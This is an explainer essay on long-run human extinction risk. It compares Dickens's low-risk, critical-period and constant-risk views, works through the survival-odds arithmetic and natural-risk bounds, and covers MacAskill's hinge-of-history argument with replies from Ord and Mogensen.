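# Three views of long-run extinction risk: very low now, high until a critical period ends, or high for good

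## Annual risk, survival odds and the three views

Human extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, whether from a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike or from something people do, such as releasing an engineered disease. Philosophers, economists and risk researchers have put numbers on it, and their numbers for the present differ by a factor of about two hundred. They also disagree about the long run: the risk might fall to almost nothing, or it might stay where it is for as long as there are people. Michael Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, wrote that one of three claims must be true:

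1. The yearly probability of extinction is already very low, around 0.001% or less.
2. The probability is fairly high at present, but it will drop dramatically if humanity gets through the current crucial period.
3. The probability is fairly high and will stay that way indefinitely. Humanity will then very probably die out within 10,000 to 100,000 years, and it has something like one chance in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) of lasting ten million.

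These are the low-risk view, the critical-period view and the constant-risk view. Many authors call the critical-period view the "time of perils" hypothesis. Dickens was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He thought the critical-period view was the most common among effective altruists who focus on the long term. He found the constant-risk view the least plausible, though he admitted he had no detailed argument against it, only a prior sense that it was unlikely. The three views may not cover every possibility.

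Dickens came to the three views while asking how fast a charitable fund should spend its money. Money spent now helps people now, while money left invested grows and can pay for more help later. He used a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928, in which the answer depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. The higher the rate, the faster the fund should spend. Extinction risk is one of several things that raise the rate. A government might also seize the fund, later trustees might drift away from the founder's values, or an economic collapse or the arrival of superintelligent AI might make money worthless. Dickens estimated that extinction risk contributed a fairly small amount, 0.001% to 0.2% a year, compared with roughly 0.5% for the risk that institutions fail or drift from their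 values. But a fund can last for centuries, so he also wanted a rate for the distant future, and for that he had to ask whether today's extinction risk could continue.

### From a yearly risk to the odds of survival

Annual extinction risk, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given year if it has survived until then. Write it as *h*. Survival probability is the probability that humanity still exists at a given future date. If *h* is the same every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, through two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and through *t* years with probability

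(1 − *h*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*ht*)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is good whenever *h* is small, and it shows that the odds depend only on the product of the rate and the time. A thousand years at 0.1% a year is about as dangerous as a hundred years at 1%.

Most published estimates cover a century or the period up to a date such as 2100, so they need to be converted to yearly risks before they can be compared. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years implies a five in six chance of getting through the century. The yearly chance of getting through is the hundredth root of that, about 0.9982, which leaves a yearly risk of about 0.18%. Dividing one-sixth by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is a little too low because humanity faces the risk in later years only if it has survived the earlier ones. This error hardly matters at one in six, but it does at 50%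 per century, where division gives 0.5% and the correct yearly risk is 0.69%.

The annual risk also depends on the number of years used to calculate it. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, whose answers put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. That is 0.26% a year over the eighty years from 2020, the highest estimate Dickens collected, but 0.23% over the ninety-two years from the survey. Dickens's lowest estimate, 0.0013% a year, comes from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put the risk at 0.13% for a century. That figure excludes AI, for which they gave a separate range of 0 to 10%.

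These yearly rates all look tiny, but over long periods they give very different odds of survival. Dickens worked out two cases. At 0.2% a year, *ht* over 10,000 years is 20, so humanity's chance of lasting that long is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 0.0013% a year, *ht* is only 0.13, so humanity has an 88% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 27% chance of lasting 100,000. The table compares these rates with two others, assuming each stays constant.

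| Annual risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 82% | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10^87 | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10^43 | 1,000 years |
| 0.0013% | 99.9% | 88% | 27% | 77,000 years |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 100,000 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by 18 percentage points over a single century, and two sensible people might disagree by that much after reading the same evidence. Over 10,000 years, one row implies near-certain extinction and the other implies probable survival.

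The bottom row also shows that a constant annual risk of 0.0023%, far below 0.2%, is enough to give Dickens's one chance in a googol of lasting ten million years. At 0.001%, the ceiling of the low-risk view, the chance of lasting that long is about 4 in 10^44 if the rate never falls. So somebody who holds the low-risk view and expects humanity to last for geological ages must think that the risk is far below 0.001%, or that it will keep falling. At a constant 0.001%, humanity would last another 100,000 years on average, about half as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

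The formula also works when the annual risk changes over time, if *h* stands for the average rate over the whole period (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*). The critical-period view can therefore combine high present risk with a long future. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.2% a year for two centuries and 0.001% a year after that. The average over 10,000 years is then about 0.005%, and humanity has a 61% chance of lasting that long. If the risk stayed at 0.2%, the chance would be 1 in 500 million. Most of the danger comes in the first two centuries, which humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. The remaining 9,800 years lower the chance of survival by only another six percentage points.

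Survival odds also explain why extinction risk belongs in a discount rate, even for someone with no pure time preference, meaning someone who does not value a benefit less merely because it comes later. (Ramsey thought pure time preference "ethically indefensible".) A project that would save 100 lives a century from now can do so only if there are still people to save. The Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this gives about a 90% chance of surviving the century. The project's expected benefit is therefore about 90 lives, the same as if the 100 were discounted at 0.1% a year. This discount reflects the chance that the later lives will never exist, rather than a judgement that they are worth less. An individual's death is somewhat different, since others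 can inherit what that person would have enjoyed. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in their economic model that having children can partly or fully offset individual mortality risk, whereas the risk of human extinction is an indispensable part of the discount rate. *The discount rate is not zero* reports Ord's proposal to discount only by the yearly chance of catastrophe from all sources together, which he says must change over time.

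### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Ord's one in six is an estimate of existential catastrophe, not just extinction. In *The Precipice*, he defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would other things, and Greaves (2023) gives several examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

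Greaves also points out that not every extinction is a catastrophe in the relevant sense. Humanity has to end at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, and it would be odd to count that as a disaster for anyone to prevent. Nor need it be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, or if some other intelligent and sentient beings took its place. What people worry about, she concludes, is the *premature* extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. (She takes it for granted, for the sake of the definition, that this would be enormously bad, while noting that some philosophers deny it.)

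Premature extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so if the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.18%, the yearly risk of premature extinction is at most 0.18% and may be much lower. The difference also matters for discounting. A medicine discovered today might still cure people living under a permanent world dictatorship, so the chance of dictatorship is not a reason to discount future benefits in the way that the chance of extinction is.

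Published estimates often mix the two, or include milder outcomes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review of how researchers produce such figures, covers some studies of human extinction and others of less severe global catastrophes. Even the low figure that Dickens took from Pamlin and Armstrong, 0.13% per century, may cover more than extinction. According to Elektor's *Technology's Part In Existential Risk To Humanity*, their report deals with risks that could bring about the collapse of civilisation "or even human extinction". If part of the 0.13% is the risk of collapse, the figure for extinction alone is lower.

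### Natural and human-caused risk

Natural risk comes from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Human-caused (or anthropogenic) risk comes from human activity and technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and advanced AI. We have much more evidence about natural risk, because our ancestors lived with natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but never faced most of the human-caused ones.

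Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use that long record to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk, working backwards from survival time to yearly risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

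One in 87,000 is about 0.00115% a year, almost exactly the ceiling of the low-risk view. Natural hazards alone therefore cannot produce a present risk of 0.1% or 0.2%. If the risk today is that high, people are responsible for roughly 99% of it or more, and the disagreement between the three views is almost entirely about human-caused risk. The two kinds of risk can overlap. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a disease that emerges naturally and that modern technology then helps to spread. They stress that their limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, which excludes nuclear and biological warfare.

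That caveat weakens Dickens's main reason for doubting that a high risk could last. He found a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving another 10,000 years "extremely suspect" for a species that has already survived 200,000. But for nearly all of that time nobody had the means to wipe out humanity, so our survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes are not very dangerous. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and at a risk of 0.2% a year humanity would have had an 85% chance of surviving that long.

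## Must one of the three views be true?

Dickens's list of three claims may be incomplete. It looks complete because it seems to follow from two yes-or-no questions: is the annual risk of extinction high now, and will it be low later? But two such questions have four possible pairs of answers.

| | Risk is low later | Risk is high later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is low now | Low-risk view | Not clearly on the list |
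| Risk is high now | Critical-period view | Constant-risk view |

### Low now and high later

Dickens wrote that the annual probability of extinction "is quite low", without mentioning a date. If he meant that it is low now and will stay low, his list leaves out the case in the top right-hand corner, where the risk is low today and rises later. If he meant only that it is low today, the low-risk view includes that case and the list covers all four. But then the low-risk view implies nothing about later risk. He concluded that, on either the low-risk or the critical-period view, extinction risk would have almost no effect on the discount rate for the distant future, and that doesn't follow if the risk is 0.001% a year today and 0.2% a year from 2200 onwards.

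The missing case is plausible, and it may already have happened once. In 1900 people faced little risk of extinction beyond natural hazards. If the risk today is 0.1% or 0.2% a year, then in 1900 it was low and about to become high. It could rise again if somebody invents a technology more dangerous than any we have. Michael Aird, who had compiled the database of risk estimates that Dickens used, commented under the essay that humanity could plausibly enter a new state with a higher background risk, driven by its own activities. Ord is more hopeful about new technology. In a passage that Aird quotes in *What is existential security* (2020), Ord raises the possibility that the number of new human-caused risks is limited, because technology may eventually reach a ceiling.

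Two changes would fix the list. The low-risk view should be that the annual risk is low now *and will stay low*, which is how Dickens used it when he discussed discount rates. The list then needs a fourth view, that the risk is low now but will rise.

### Risks between low and high

Even four claims leave gaps unless every risk counts as either low or high. Dickens put low risk at about 0.001% a year or less. He set no minimum for high risk, but his main example was 0.2%, and he also counted a 0.1% yearly chance as high when discussing AI. Risks between 0.001% and 0.1% a year, a hundredfold range, are neither low nor high by these figures.

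Serious estimates fall in this range. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates come to 0.0013% a year without AI and up to about 0.1% with it, which spans the range almost exactly. The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year is at the upper edge. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this figure would give a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, so it surely counts as high. A risk of 0.01% a year is harder to classify. It amounts to about 1% a century, which many people would call low, but humanity would last only 10,000 years on average and would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000 years.

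We can close most of the gap by defining high risk by its consequences. On Dickens's account of the constant-risk view, humanity very probably dies out within 100,000 years, and a constant risk of 0.003% a year is enough to make that 95% likely. He also puts the chance of lasting ten million years at one in a googol, which requires a risk of only 0.0023% a year. (His own example of 0.2% a year gives a far smaller chance, about 10^−8,700.) By this standard, nearly every risk above the low-risk ceiling is high.

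But 0.003% a year is only 0.3% a century. Few people who believe in a critical period have a danger that small in mind, and it would be strange to call a century critical if humanity had a 99.7% chance of surviving it. A risk can be low over the next hundred years and still be high enough to make extinction very likely over geological time.

### Risks that come and go, or fall slowly

Extinction risk may repeatedly rise and fall, in which case there is no single answer to whether it will be low later. Dickens imagined a similar pattern for the economy, with 10,000-year cycles in which technology develops, the world economy becomes interconnected and everything collapses. Suppose each cycle also brought two centuries of extinction risk at 0.2% a year, as people rediscovered dangerous technologies, followed by 9,800 years at 0.001% a year.

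The risk would then be low 98% of the time. Humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving one such cycle, but a 0.7% chance of surviving ten, which would take 100,000 years. If the dangerous centuries came only once, at the start, humanity would have a 25% chance of surviving those 100,000 years. In both cases, a future year picked at random would almost certainly have a low risk, so we can learn little about humanity's prospects from a typical year.

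The risk could also fall too slowly for the critical-period view, which Dickens described as a dramatic drop after a crucial period. If it started at 0.2% a year and fell by a tenth every century, it would take about 660 years to reach 0.1% and another 4,400 to reach 0.001%. For most of that time the risk would be between low and high, and the crucial period would have no obvious end date. The constant-risk view wouldn't fit either, because humanity would have about a 14% chance of surviving the whole decline and everything after it.

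### If humanity dies out first

Aird also questioned Dickens's claim that a lasting high risk seemed unlikely given what we already know. Aird said it was unlikely by definition, because a long enough run of dangerous years nearly always ends in extinction. Dickens answered that he had been thinking of humanity's 200,000-year record, which made it hard to believe that humanity had almost no chance of surviving another 200,000 years.

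This led Aird to ask whether Dickens's statement that the high risk would "maintain indefinitely" covered a future where the risk stays high for a while and then humanity dies out. He thought this an odd use of the words, because once humanity is extinct it can't go extinct again. He had taken the phrase to mean that the risk stays high for a very long time and people survive it anyway. He also asked whether the critical-period view included futures in which humanity doesn't survive the critical period. He was left unsure whether to divide his belief between two of the views or among all three.

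Both questions have the same answer, because the annual risk for any year applies only *if humanity has survived until then*. The constant-risk view describes how dangerous each year would be for anyone who reached it, so it could be true even if humanity died out in 2090. So could the critical-period view. Similarly, a surgeon who tells a patient that she will be perfectly healthy if she survives an operation may be right even if she dies during it.

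If humanity did die out in 2090, though, history would look the same on both views, with some dangerous decades followed by extinction. The views would differ only about what would have happened if humanity had survived.

### The same argument applied to AGI

Dickens used the same three-way split for the yearly chance that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human. This chance could be low, high now but lower later, or high for good. He rejected a low chance because the expert surveys he used in 2020 implied an average of about 1.1% a year. He also rejected a chance that stays high, because if nobody had built AGI after a thousand years, there would surely be some fundamental barrier to building it.

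The arithmetic supports him. If AGI has a 1.13% chance of arriving each year, the chance of a thousand years passing without it is about 1 in 86,000. People who had waited that long would have good reason to think the estimate had been wrong. Someone who started out 99% confident in the 1.13% figure, and gave only a 1% chance to AGI being impossible, should by then be 99.9% sure that it is impossible. In *Writing*, a page that collects his shorter pieces, Ord recommends a very broad probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Anyone with such a distribution will usually expect the yearly chance to fall eventually if AI keeps failing to arrive.

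Extinction, like AGI, can happen only once. Dickens pointed out that economic collapse is different because a civilisation can collapse, recover and collapse again. A high rate of collapse could therefore continue for thousands of years, but humanity would have to be extraordinarily lucky to survive a high risk of extinction for that long.

But the argument about AGI is much weaker when applied to extinction. At a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for a thousand years, so its survival would be only modest evidence that the estimate had been too high. That evidence would also be about dangers humanity had already faced. If a fundamental barrier has blocked AGI for a thousand years, it will still be there next year, but we would learn little about the risk from a new kind of weapon by living safely with nuclear weapons for a thousand years.

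### Adding up the risk over all future time

One way to cover every possibility is to add together the annual extinction risks for every future year. The total is either finite or infinite, and humanity has some chance of lasting for ever only if the total is finite.

To see why, write the risks in successive years as *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on. Humanity's chance of getting through all of them is

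(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)… ≈ e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …))

If the sum grows without limit, humanity's chance of survival shrinks to zero. If it settles at a finite number, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever, provided that no single year brings certain extinction. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, use this condition to work out whether someone could live for ever by storing copies of themselves in different places. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies similar reasoning to anything that can survive or perish, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive. He concludes that there is no hope of lasting for ever unless the chance of surviving each year rises towards certainty.

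A constant risk of 0.001% a year, the ceiling of the low-risk view, adds up to a total of 10 over a million years, which leaves humanity a survival chance of e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The total grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. A constant risk of 0.2% also makes extinction certain, only sooner, so the two risks are on the same side of this division, although Dickens put them in opposite claims.

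Now suppose that the risk is 0.2 for the first century, or 0.2% a year, and halves every century after that. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, which comes to 0.4, and humanity has a 67% chance of lasting for ever. By a formula of Eubanks, the infinite future is exactly as dangerous as two centuries at the starting level. (If 0.2 is the plain probability of dying out in the first century, rather than a rate, the answer is 65%.)

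Ord has a similar example, which *What is existential security* reproduces. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last about a hundred centuries on average before an existential catastrophe. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering one. People living through the first thousand years would hardly notice the difference, since humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long would be 90% in the first case and 94% in the second.

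A falling risk does not always give humanity a chance of surviving forever, however. Suppose the annual risk is 1/(500 + *t*), where *t* is the number of years from now. The risk falls from 0.2% now to 0.1% after 500 years and 0.001% after 99,500, and keeps falling towards zero. The chance of surviving to year *t* is then 500/(500 + *t*), which is 50% after 500 years and 0.5% after 99,500, and also falls towards zero. This world fits the critical-period view in the sense that the risk is high now and very low later, yet humanity is certain to die out eventually.

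| Annual risk | Level now | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | A million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.001% | 90% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 0.2% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/(500 + *t*) | 0.2% | 5% | 0.05% | 0 |

Humanity's chance of lasting for ever depends on how fast the risk falls. Sandberg and Armstrong consider risks that fall in proportion to a power of time, *t*^(−α), and find that the total over all time is finite only if α is greater than 1. The risk of 1/(500 + *t*) is on the borderline, and its total is infinite. If the risk started at the same 0.2% but fell in inverse proportion to the square of 500 + *t*, the total would be 1 and humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting for ever.

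The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from how long it has lasted already, and it gives exactly the pattern in the borderline case. The chance of lasting another *Y* times the present age is 1/(1 + *Y*), so something 500 years old has a 500/(500 + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* years. For a species 200,000 years old, the rule implies a 2% chance of lasting another ten million years. The risk is 0.0005% a year today and falls for ever, but its total over all future years is still infinite. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that the rule cannot be right in general because it ignores everything else we know. It gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. His objection is to using the rule to make forecasts, and it does not affect the arithmetic of a slowly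 falling risk.

A finite total also requires a finite total from each source of risk. If humanity removed all the dangers it creates but still faced a small constant risk from something like a giant comet, the sum would again grow without limit. *The discount rate is not zero* calls it plausible that people could build enough resilience to eliminate natural risks, but expresses doubt that total risk will fall to zero within a few centuries.

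"For ever" is an unrealistic standard. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the universe may one day be unable to support life, or even matter stable enough to store information. If there is an end date, a small constant risk may add up to little. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year that lasts for a trillion years. The yearly risks add up to only about 1%, though with no end date their sum would be infinite. For practical purposes, it makes more sense to choose a period and consider the total risk over it. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an average risk of about 0.00007% a year, about a fourteenth of the low-risk view's upper limit.

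Logic can guarantee a list like Dickens's if a single number separates low risk from high. With 0.001% as the dividing line, exactly one of these four claims must be true:

- The risk is at or below 0.001% now and will never rise above it.
- The risk is at or below 0.001% now but will rise above it at some point.
- The risk is above 0.001% now but will one day fall to that level or lower for good.
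- The risk is above 0.001% now and will never fall to that level for good.

Any other dividing line would work as well. But "never fall for good" is a much weaker claim than "stay high". If, after today's danger had passed, the risk were almost zero except for one year in every million when it reached 0.002%, it would never fall for good, yet humanity could easily last ten million years. Dickens's one chance in a googol depends on the *average* risk over the whole ten million years, and listing the possibilities can't tell us how high that average will be.

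## The view that present risk is very low, and the estimates for and against it

On the low-risk view, humanity has at most about one chance in 1,000 of dying out in the next hundred years, counting everything from asteroids to engineered diseases. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because humanity has never gone extinct. The best evidence for a low figure is how long people have already survived natural hazards.

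### From 200,000 years of survival to a yearly risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated natural extinction risk from how long humanity has survived, rather than by adding up the risk from each known hazard. They chose this method because the individual risks are very uncertain and a list might leave out hazards that nobody has discovered. Survival time accounts for undiscovered hazards, since humanity has survived those too.

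They assume a constant rate of natural extinction, μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. Statisticians call the chance of surviving for *t* years at a given rate, e^(−μ*t*), the likelihood of that rate. Over 200,000 years, it is one in a million if

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

which is the near-certain limit of 1 in 14,000 a year. The probable limit of 1 in 87,000 comes from a likelihood of one in ten, or μ = ln(10) / 200,000.

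A longer record lowers both limits. Counting from early human bones found in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old, gives about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting from the split with the Neanderthals, some 588,000 years ago, gives about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 255,000.

A likelihood of one in ten translates into a 10% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 if we start by treating every rate as equally probable. Somebody with independent reasons to think that nature is very dangerous to humans would end up with a higher probability, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for such reasons elsewhere and found none. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year. Human-like species in the fossil record lasted for a median of about 620,000 years, and *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million. There have been only 18 mass extinctions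 in 541 million years, counting the minor ones along with the famous five.

By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, much more often than once every 87,000 years. But most of them probably don't come close to killing everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

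### Could only survivors have seen this record?

A species can date its own fossils only if it has survived long enough to learn how. If learning takes 200,000 years, every species that does so will find that it has survived at least that long, whether its risk of extinction was low or it was extraordinarily lucky. Our own long survival would then be no evidence that the risk is low, because we had to survive this long to be able to study it.

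Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest, the ability has the same probability of arising each year. If that probability is so small that the ability would normally take billions of years to arise, the likelihood of a rate μ is (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μ*t*) instead of e^(−μ*t*). The limit of 1 in 87,000 then becomes about 1 in 51,000, while the stricter limit changes only slightly, from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

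The correction is small because species that learn to date fossils in a very dangerous world mostly do so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few species that learned would mostly have done so within a thousand years or so, and their history would be short, unlike ours. Two more elaborate models, one in which the yearly chance of learning rises over time and one in which several steps have to happen in order, give similar results unless their settings make learning early almost impossible.

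The fourth model is the strongest version of the objection. If every species needs exactly 195,000 years to develop writing and science, our first 195,000 years of survival are not evidence of low risk, and the remaining 5,000 are too few to rule out a risk as high as 1 in 10,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who attributes our survival to that much luck must also believe that humans could not instead have been lucky enough to develop writing and science early. The archaeological evidence suggests that the timing was quite variable. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as long as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

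So the objection weakens the limit a little without overturning it.

### Why the limit leaves human-caused risk open

The limit does not cover dangers that our ancestors never faced, and people have lived with those for too short a time to set a similarly low limit on them. Applying the same method to the roughly eighty years since the first nuclear weapons gives a one-in-ten limit of ln(10) / 80, or nearly 3% a year. Survival alone therefore can't rule out a human-caused risk almost three thousand times as high as the low-risk ceiling of 0.001%.

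Even some natural hazards may be more dangerous than they used to be. In *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the survival record does not account for how old threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the point and use their limit to calculate how much modern conditions would have to increase the risk. Someone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must believe that modern life has multiplied the danger at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times.

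They themselves think human-caused risks are probably larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 0.03%, thirty times the low-risk view's ceiling. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative, and 1962 was not a typical year. A defender of the low-risk view can accept the example and still think the average risk is much lower.

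### MacAskill's argument against an exceptional present

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. If he was right, and humanity goes on to last for millions of years, people alive today hold an astonishing position. A vast future depends on a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, and we happen to belong to that fraction. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we should be very slow to believe this about ourselves. He had made an earlier version of the case in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*

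MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good somebody could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, rather than investing it for later. He tests the claim that you and I are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, in a civilisation that will one day settle other stars.

He begins with a prior, the probability we should give the claim before looking at any evidence about our own time. He sets it using the self-sampling assumption, under which each of us should reason as if we were a random member of the whole population. Before you know anything about how funny you are, your chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity spreads to even a thousandth of the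 stars in the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance is 1 in a million trillion.

Only extremely strong evidence could overcome a prior this low. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case for a uniquely dangerous present consists of informal arguments about the future that few outsiders have examined critically. He doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial.

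One reply is that extremely improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe it when we see it. MacAskill answers that being at the hinge of history is more like dealing a shuffled pack in perfect order, suit by suit. Anyone who saw that would conclude that nobody had shuffled the cards. He thinks someone whose reasoning puts them at the most important moment of all time should likewise suspect the reasoning. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. The Qin philosopher Li Si, for example, urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages". And people like MacAskill, who want the world to do more about extinction, have a motive to believe that the danger is great.

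MacAskill also argues that our descendants will probably be able to spend money better than we can, because he expects knowledge to keep growing. He gives the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most of the threats to humanity, and could have done little about them anyway. That person would have done better to pass any spare money down to us.

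He thinks the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and even 2% a year for another 10,000 years would bring it to 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Such rapid growth must therefore be brief, and a period of rapid invention is a likely time for someone to invent something decisive. He concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but he doubts that they are the people alive today.

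### What the argument implies about extinction risk

MacAskill's conclusion is about how much influence we have, not how much danger we are in. A high risk makes us influential only if we can reduce it and a long future depends on our doing so. He points out that if the risk stays high forever, humanity can't expect a very long future whatever we do. A reader who accepts his conclusion could therefore replace the critical-period view with either the constant-risk view or the low-risk view, since both are equally consistent with it. The reader could also keep a version of the critical-period view in which the danger lasts a thousand years and our century isn't special within that period.

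Dickens cited the 2019 post as some justification for the low-risk view but noted that MacAskill did not strongly endorse that view. MacAskill concludes that altruists should generally invest their money for later use. He also says he would very much like the world to do more to prevent extinction, even if its probability is low.

In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord objected to the prior and proposed a Jeffreys prior instead, a standard way of starting from near-ignorance about how often something happens. If a decisive event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each century, then after *n* centuries without it, a Jeffreys prior gives it a 1/(2*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. That chance is about 1 in 4,000 if we count the 2,000 centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and about 1 in 200 if we count only the hundred or so since farming began. These figures are for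 a century rather than for a million individuals, but overcoming them takes far less evidence than overcoming 1 in 100 million.

MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He objects that the answer depends heavily on where the counting starts, which is why the two figures above differ by a factor of twenty. He also says that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. Indeed, someone applying it at the time of the first *Homo sapiens* would have given only about a 1.3% chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the decisive event. He adds that nobody would use such a prior to estimate their chance of being the funniest person ever, and he sees no reason to treat influence differently.

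That last comparison seems weak, because the funniest person in history doesn't prevent anyone funnier from being born, whereas extinction leaves nobody to be influential afterwards. If a decisive event can happen only once, it is more likely to come early in a potentially endless history than at any given later time. MacAskill accepts that earlier centuries are more likely to have people in them, but he wants to account for this separately from the prior.

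Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects instead that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that extinction was not coming soon, and preventing it would not be urgent.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for a serious chance of early extinction. This greatly raises the prior, because under the self-sampling assumption the prior is the expected value of one divided by the size of the future, E(1/*N*), rather than one divided by the expected size, 1/E(*N*). Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that ten million centuries remain. The chance that our century is the most influential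 of those remaining is then slightly over 10%, because if this century is the last, it is bound to be the most influential one left. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries, about nine million, would wrongly give a chance of 1 in 9 million.

Mogensen's own example is about individuals. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior probability that a given person alive today is among the million most influential people still to come is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. That probability is still only about 1 in 77,000, mainly because a million people are a small part of any generation.

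The correction helps less than it appears to, because nearly all of the 10% in the example comes from the future in which humanity dies out this century. If humanity survives, our chance of having lived in the most influential century is as small as MacAskill said. The correction also shows that calculating this prior requires an estimate of near-term extinction risk, and a higher estimate gives a higher prior. The argument is therefore circular for a reader who wants to know how high the risk is.

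Mogensen is also unconvinced by the argument from the past. MacAskill relies on the claim that we are more influential than anyone before us, which is itself the kind of claim that the self-sampling assumption makes improbable. It is also unclear what counts as spending rather than investing. If investing means using resources now for the sake of the distant future, then all work to prevent extinction is investment, and none of it counts towards how influential the present is.

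MacAskill's argument gives us a reason to be suspicious when people claim that their own century is the decisive one, but it can't justify a risk estimate as low as 0.001%.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

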